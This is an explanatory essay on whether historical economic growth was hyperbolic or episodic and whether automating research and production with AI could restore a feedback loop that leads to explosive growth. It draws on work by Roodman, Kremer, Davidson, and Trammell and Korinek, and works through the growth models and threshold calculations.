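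Christiano argued that discarding bad data removes evidence against continuous acceleration as well as evidence for it. He also thought that continuous acceleration fits growth since 1500, a better-measured period, well, while a sequence of three exponentials fits it very poorly despite having more adjustable parameters. He suspected that China would have industrialized within a few centuries of Europe, a small gap in a model where random shocks can shift events by about 500 years. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Population growth after 1500 also owed much to a one-time event, the arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize in the Old World. This is reasonable, but a hypothesis that lets the transition take any shape is hard to test.

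If growth followed a smooth trend, the problem is instead to explain why the acceleration stopped. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy attributes this to the demographic transition of the late nineteenth century, after which higher output no longer led to a larger workforce.

In the same discussion, Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, noted that the gains from any single invention eventually level off, and that steady growth can consist of many such gains in close succession. Total output can therefore grow smoothly even when parts of the economy change suddenly, which makes it a poor guide to either view. A dramatic improvement in manufacturing in 1300, for example, would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was agricultural.

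The record does not settle the dispute. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a reply to Garfinkel, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are in the past.

### What the survey needs from history

Even if growth has accelerated in jumps, another jump would not be unlikely. Garfinkel thought that, because the growth rate has already jumped twice, a simple extrapolation would put the chance of at least one more above 50 percent. But that estimate doesn't specify when the jump would happen, so it is of little use for judging the chance of one this century.

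The argument in the 2023 NBER version requires only one clear change of growth regime, not a hyperbola. Both sides accept that such a change happened, and the version's wording fits the episodic view slightly better. But if the Industrial Revolution happened because a particular barrier fell, such as dependence on energy from plants, it is a useful precedent only if AI removes a comparable barrier. Trammell and Korinek suggest that this barrier is the need for human labor, in research as well as in production. Their argument for this comes from the models in the rest of the survey.

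Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities of their own, but a footnote refers readers to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu for an overall assessment. If artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a skilled human) arrives this century, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that economic growth becomes at least ten times faster at about 50 percent. A tenfold increase from today's rate of roughly 3 percent would bring growth to about 30 percent a year. An increase of that size has a precedent, since world output grew about ten times faster in recent decades than it did from 1500 to 1820, but that change took more than a century.

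## The 2025 revision and the 2026 article: a growth model that explains the history

In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek dropped the charts of output per person that opened the 2023 NBER version. They now cite Roodman's paper only once in the text, in the section on full automation, where they write that Kremer's 1993 model explains the superexponential growth of population over a million years. They cite Roodman for the stronger description "arguably roughly hyperbolic".

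The citation is slightly loose, because Roodman fitted total output rather than population, and only from 10,000 BCE. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, he explained that he considered output a better indicator of the capacity for innovation. But until 1800 output and population largely grew together, so a curve that fits one roughly fits the other.

The 2026 article by Trammell and Korinek is on pages 589 to 611 of its volume. Its text was not available for comparison with the 2025 revision, so it is unconfirmed whether the article keeps the sentence about Roodman. The equations below come from the revision.

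### The condition for hyperbolic growth

Roodman's name comes up in a section about the future because the same two equations can describe an automated economy and a premodern one. The first equation is about production:

Y ∝ A × K^α

Here Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to capital. The second equation is about research:

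growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × K^ξ

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and ξ measures how strongly capital speeds up research. The population stays constant.

Now suppose that people reinvest a steady share of output, so that capital keeps pace with it. Putting K in place of Y in the first equation gives K ∝ A × K^α, and solving for K gives

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)).

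With this expression in place of K, the research equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

Technology's growth rate now depends only on the level of technology. If ξ/(1−α) is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth is hyperbolic. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if ξ/(1−α) is smaller, growth slows down. With an exponent of −1, for example, technology improves by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

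The survey's version of Roodman's power law also explains it. When the model is written in terms of output, his exponent B equals ξ − β(1−α), so economists can try to measure the parts of B separately.

The term 1−α is the share of income that goes to inputs people cannot accumulate by reinvesting. Today those inputs are mostly labor, but after full automation they would be natural resources, whose share Trammell and Korinek put below 5 percent. They conclude that scarce resources would not prevent hyperbolic growth as long as capital contributes more than a negligible amount to research.

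### Kremer's model

If L, the number of people, replaces K, the equations describe an economy in which people do all the producing and inventing, and population keeps pace with output. This is a Malthusian economy, with land as the fixed factor.

Kremer set out such a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In its simplest version, β is zero and technology grows at a rate proportional to population, because everyone has the same chance of coming up with an idea and any number of people can use it. Better technology raises output, and population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. The larger population then produces ideas faster. If half of all income goes to land, doubling technology eventually quadruples the population. Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, a claim that *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*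 later tested as the "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis".

Kremer offered two kinds of evidence. For the first, he compared the growth rate of world population with its size from one million BCE onward, and found that they rose together until recent times. That result depends on the early population estimates, which are doubtful.

The other evidence is a natural experiment that began at the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut several populations off from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have had the most advanced technology by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. Eurasia and Africa, joined by land, were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The population of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This ranking fits the theory well, but it covers only five regions, which also differed in climate, crops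 and animals. The evidence supports the link between population and ideas more than it supports any particular growth curve.

### An illustration with modern research returns

Whether the loop is strong enough to make growth hyperbolic depends on how research responds to effort. Let λ be the return to research effort as a whole. When capital can do all research, ξ equals λ. In the Malthusian case, λ is the return to extra people.

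In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues estimated that λ is about one-third of β. In a semi-endogenous growth model, the long-run growth rate of technology is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so one can infer the ratio by comparing the two growth rates. A ratio of one-third means that research effort has to rise eightfold each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate.

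The table compares this eightfold requirement with the growth in capital or population that a doubling of technology allows. The numbers are illustrative, not the survey's calibration.

| Income share of the fixed factor | Rise in capital or people when technology doubles | One-third divided by the share | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about a millionfold | 6.7 | hyperbolic |
| 20% | 32-fold | 1.7 | hyperbolic |
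| 33% | 8-fold | 1 | exponential |
| 50% | 4-fold | 0.67 | slowing |

With a share of 5 percent, roughly the upper limit for natural resources today, the result is far above the threshold of 1. But the millionfold rise would take twenty doublings of capital. The condition compares the economy before and after capital has caught up with technology, so it shows that growth would speed up but not how soon.

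The bottom row complicates the historical analogy. If land took more than a third of income in farming societies, then research returns like those in the modern United States would have produced slowing growth, not the acceleration that Kremer sought to explain. For growth to accelerate, either land's share must have been lower or ideas must have become harder to find more slowly than they do now. Both are possible, and Bloom and colleagues did not study the distant past. Still, the model explains history only with values that nobody has measured for that period.

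### How the demographic transition broke the loop

The Malthusian loop requires extra output to turn into extra people. In the demographic transition, death rates fell, then birth rates fell, and richer families came to have fewer children. Davidson dates the break in this loop to around 1880. Kremer had allowed for something similar in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income at first and then falls as people get richer.

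Davidson objects that Roodman's projection ignores this change and extrapolates the strength of the old loop into the future. He at first thought Roodman's model deserved more weight than standard forecasts, because those simply assume that technology grows exponentially. He changed his mind because semi-endogenous growth models can explain both periods. Growth accelerated while output determined population, and became roughly steady when the number of researchers grew at a roughly steady rate. If population levels off, these models predict that growth will gradually slow.

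One reply to this objection is that Roodman's multi-factor model can explode even with a constant population, because output also feeds capital and research. Davidson granted this but pointed out that an explosion would then require more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with the past century. The survey's condition supports him, because if labor is the fixed factor and takes two-thirds of income, the calculation in the table gives 0.5, well below the threshold.

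World population has more than quadrupled since 1880, but growth has not. This is evidence against the simplest version of Kremer's model, in which growth should rise in proportion to population. It is consistent with versions in which ideas get harder to find, because much of the added research effort then goes into offsetting that difficulty.

### Capital in place of people

In slides for a 2026 talk, Korinek divided economic history into three ages. In the Malthusian age, labor was reproducible and land was the bottleneck, while in the industrial age labor became the bottleneck. In the age of AI, labor would be reproducible again because people could build it. People would invest output in machines, which would produce goods and ideas, and the ideas would raise output further.

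Davidson accepts that AI could restore the loop in this way, but argues that Roodman's equation can't predict when, because it assumes the loop is already running. The speed could also differ greatly from the historical pattern, since people can copy AI systems, and an AI researcher may need more or fewer resources than a human one.

The loop returns only if capital becomes a gross substitute for labor, which it is not today. Trammell and Korinek argue that this will probably happen eventually even without rapid progress in AI. If a machine can do all human work at a fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building.

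Automating production matters more here than automating research. If only research is automated, labor remains the fixed factor in production, and the illustration gives 0.5, as before. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate a higher ratio of λ to β, about three-fifths, which raises the result to 0.9, still just short of the threshold. They argue that researchers' average ability fell as more people went into research, a problem that AI developers could avoid by running many copies of their best model. Automating production as well would shrink the fixed factor's share from about two-thirds to 5 percent or less, and even the lower ratio would then put the result well above the threshold.

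Research automation could still bring a temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. The temporary surge could speed up the automation of production, which would make the acceleration last.

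### Limits on research and incentives

The research equation also assumes that enough effort can make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them joined it, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once, which better tools and coordination can raise.

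The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell writes that hardly anyone has studied which case applies. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues doesn't show which one does, because it gives only the ratio of λ to β, which can be the same whether both are large or both are tiny.

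Automating production could greatly raise output growth even if technological growth had a firm limit. With constant technological growth and no scarce resources, output would follow a Type I growth explosion instead of a hyperbola. If natural resources accounted for 5 percent of income, long-run output growth would be constant at 20 times the growth rate of technology, compared with about 1.5 times when labor accounts for two-thirds. Technological growth of 1 percent a year would then produce output growth of 20 percent.

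Weak incentives could also hold back research. In many growth models, companies invest in an innovation because they profit from it until a competitor finds something better. If innovations come faster, each one is profitable for less time, and at some point further research no longer pays. Aghion and his coauthors constructed a case in which partly automating research lowers growth. This problem arises from competition between private innovators, so it may be less severe where a government or a single dominant company pays for the research.

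Natural resources could also become a tighter constraint if nothing can replace them. Their share of income would then rise until the condition for hyperbolic growth no longer held. In the illustration, that happens when the share reaches one-third, so growth could accelerate for a long time before then.

### The condition with several technologies

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek generalized the condition to an economy in which better hardware and better software both increase the number of virtual researchers. The survey cites a 2025 draft of their work. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (World Commerce Review, 2026), they put the threshold for fully explosive growth at automating 13 percent of tasks.

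A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. If the number of virtual researchers is proportional to hardware quality times software quality, progress in either speeds up research on both, and the strengths of the two feedback loops add. The survey gives a ratio of λ to β of about 5 for semiconductors, whose efficiency has grown five times as fast as the workforce improving them, and of more than 1 for AI software, for a total of about 6. If AI does a fraction of research tasks, and tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, the total strength falls to that fraction of 6. Growth is explosive once the fraction exceeds one-sixth, or about 17 percent. Reinvesting output would lower the threshold further.

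The 13 percent result depends heavily on the Cobb-Douglas assumption, which rules out the possibility that tasks only humans can do will hold back everything else. With such bottlenecks, according to World Commerce Review, each additional AI worker contributes less, and the extra growth trails off unless automation keeps spreading quickly to new tasks. The four economists consider these bottlenecks important, so the figure is better read as a result about one simplified economy than as a warning level for the real one.

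In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones also emphasizes bottlenecks, which he calls "weak links". A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Jones considers an acceleration of growth distinctly possible, but expects weak links to slow it.

### No sign of acceleration in the data

Trammell and Korinek also report evidence against an approaching explosion. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus checked whether growth was speeding up, capital was taking a rising share of income, and information technology was making up a fast-growing part of the capital stock, as would be expected if computers were starting to replace labor throughout the economy. He found no acceleration in growth and no surge in the role of information technology. Capital's share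 had risen, but the increases were modest and had other plausible causes. He also found that capital and labor were still gross complements.

According to a footnote in the 2025 revision, one of its two authors is extending these tests to 2025 and has reached the same conclusions. That author also examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, where an explosion might begin if machines could build machines before they could replace workers elsewhere, and found little evidence of one there either.

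A report that Trammell co-wrote in August 2026, summarized on Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page, estimates that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. Correcting for this would leave growth near its usual 2 percent. But the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028, according to the report, enough to hide a doubling of the growth rate.

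Trammell and Korinek argue that data of this kind cannot rule out a sudden change. If the change begins with the automation of research, the theory predicts little advance warning in economic statistics. This is partly because growth starts to feed on itself only after the feedback loop crosses the threshold for hyperbolic growth. As long as human labor holds back both production and research, AI can improve a great deal without the loop reaching that threshold.

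The argument is sound, but if a theory predicts no early signs in the growth statistics, those statistics can't support it either. The tests are more informative about an explosion that begins with production, since robots that replaced workers on a large scale would show up in investment and in capital's share of income. For an explosion that begins in research, the more useful evidence is how much of the research AI systems can do without people, and whether progress speeds up as they do more of it.
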